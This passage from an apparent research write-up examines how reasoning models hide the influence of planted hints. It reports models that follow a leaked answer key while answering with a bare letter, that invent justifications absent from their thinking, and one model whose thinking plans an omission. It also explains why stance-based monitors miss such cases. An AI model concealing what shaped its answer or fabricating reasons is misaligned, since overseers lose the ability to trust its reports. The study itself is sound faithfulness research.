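The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. This share was 72.2% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, whereas models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the thinking and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

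Young read more than 60 cases closely and found three patterns. Most often, the response is just a letter. In an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's thinking reached the right option, A, then cited the supposed answer key, which had C, and settled on C. The response was "C". In other cases, the response refers vaguely to "the given information" without mentioning that it was an improperly obtained answer key. The most misleading responses contain an invented justification. DeepSeek-R1's thinking included the point that diabetes promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but its response defended option D with an explanation involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking.

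The headline figure mixes these patterns and includes one-letter responses, which can't mention anything. The thinking is also far longer than the response, so a search for words like "source" or "pattern" is more likely to match there by accident. If mentions in the thinking and the response were independent, there would be about 6,194 thinking-only cases, slightly more than the 5,820 that Young found. The 55.4% therefore doesn't show that models deliberately hide the hint. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking sometimes included a plan to leave something out, which is stronger evidence of deliberate hiding, but only for those cases. Asking every model for a short visible explanation would distinguish responses that leave out the hint's influence from those that give no explanation at all.

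Stance scores can't detect this problem. In the anatomy example, the thinking ends by choosing C and the response is C, so a judge that takes the last conclusion would call the two coherent. Li and colleagues' measure wouldn't count the case either, because the trace no longer ends with the right answer. Detecting the problem requires comparing the reasons in the thinking with those in the response, which a reader who sees only the response can't do.
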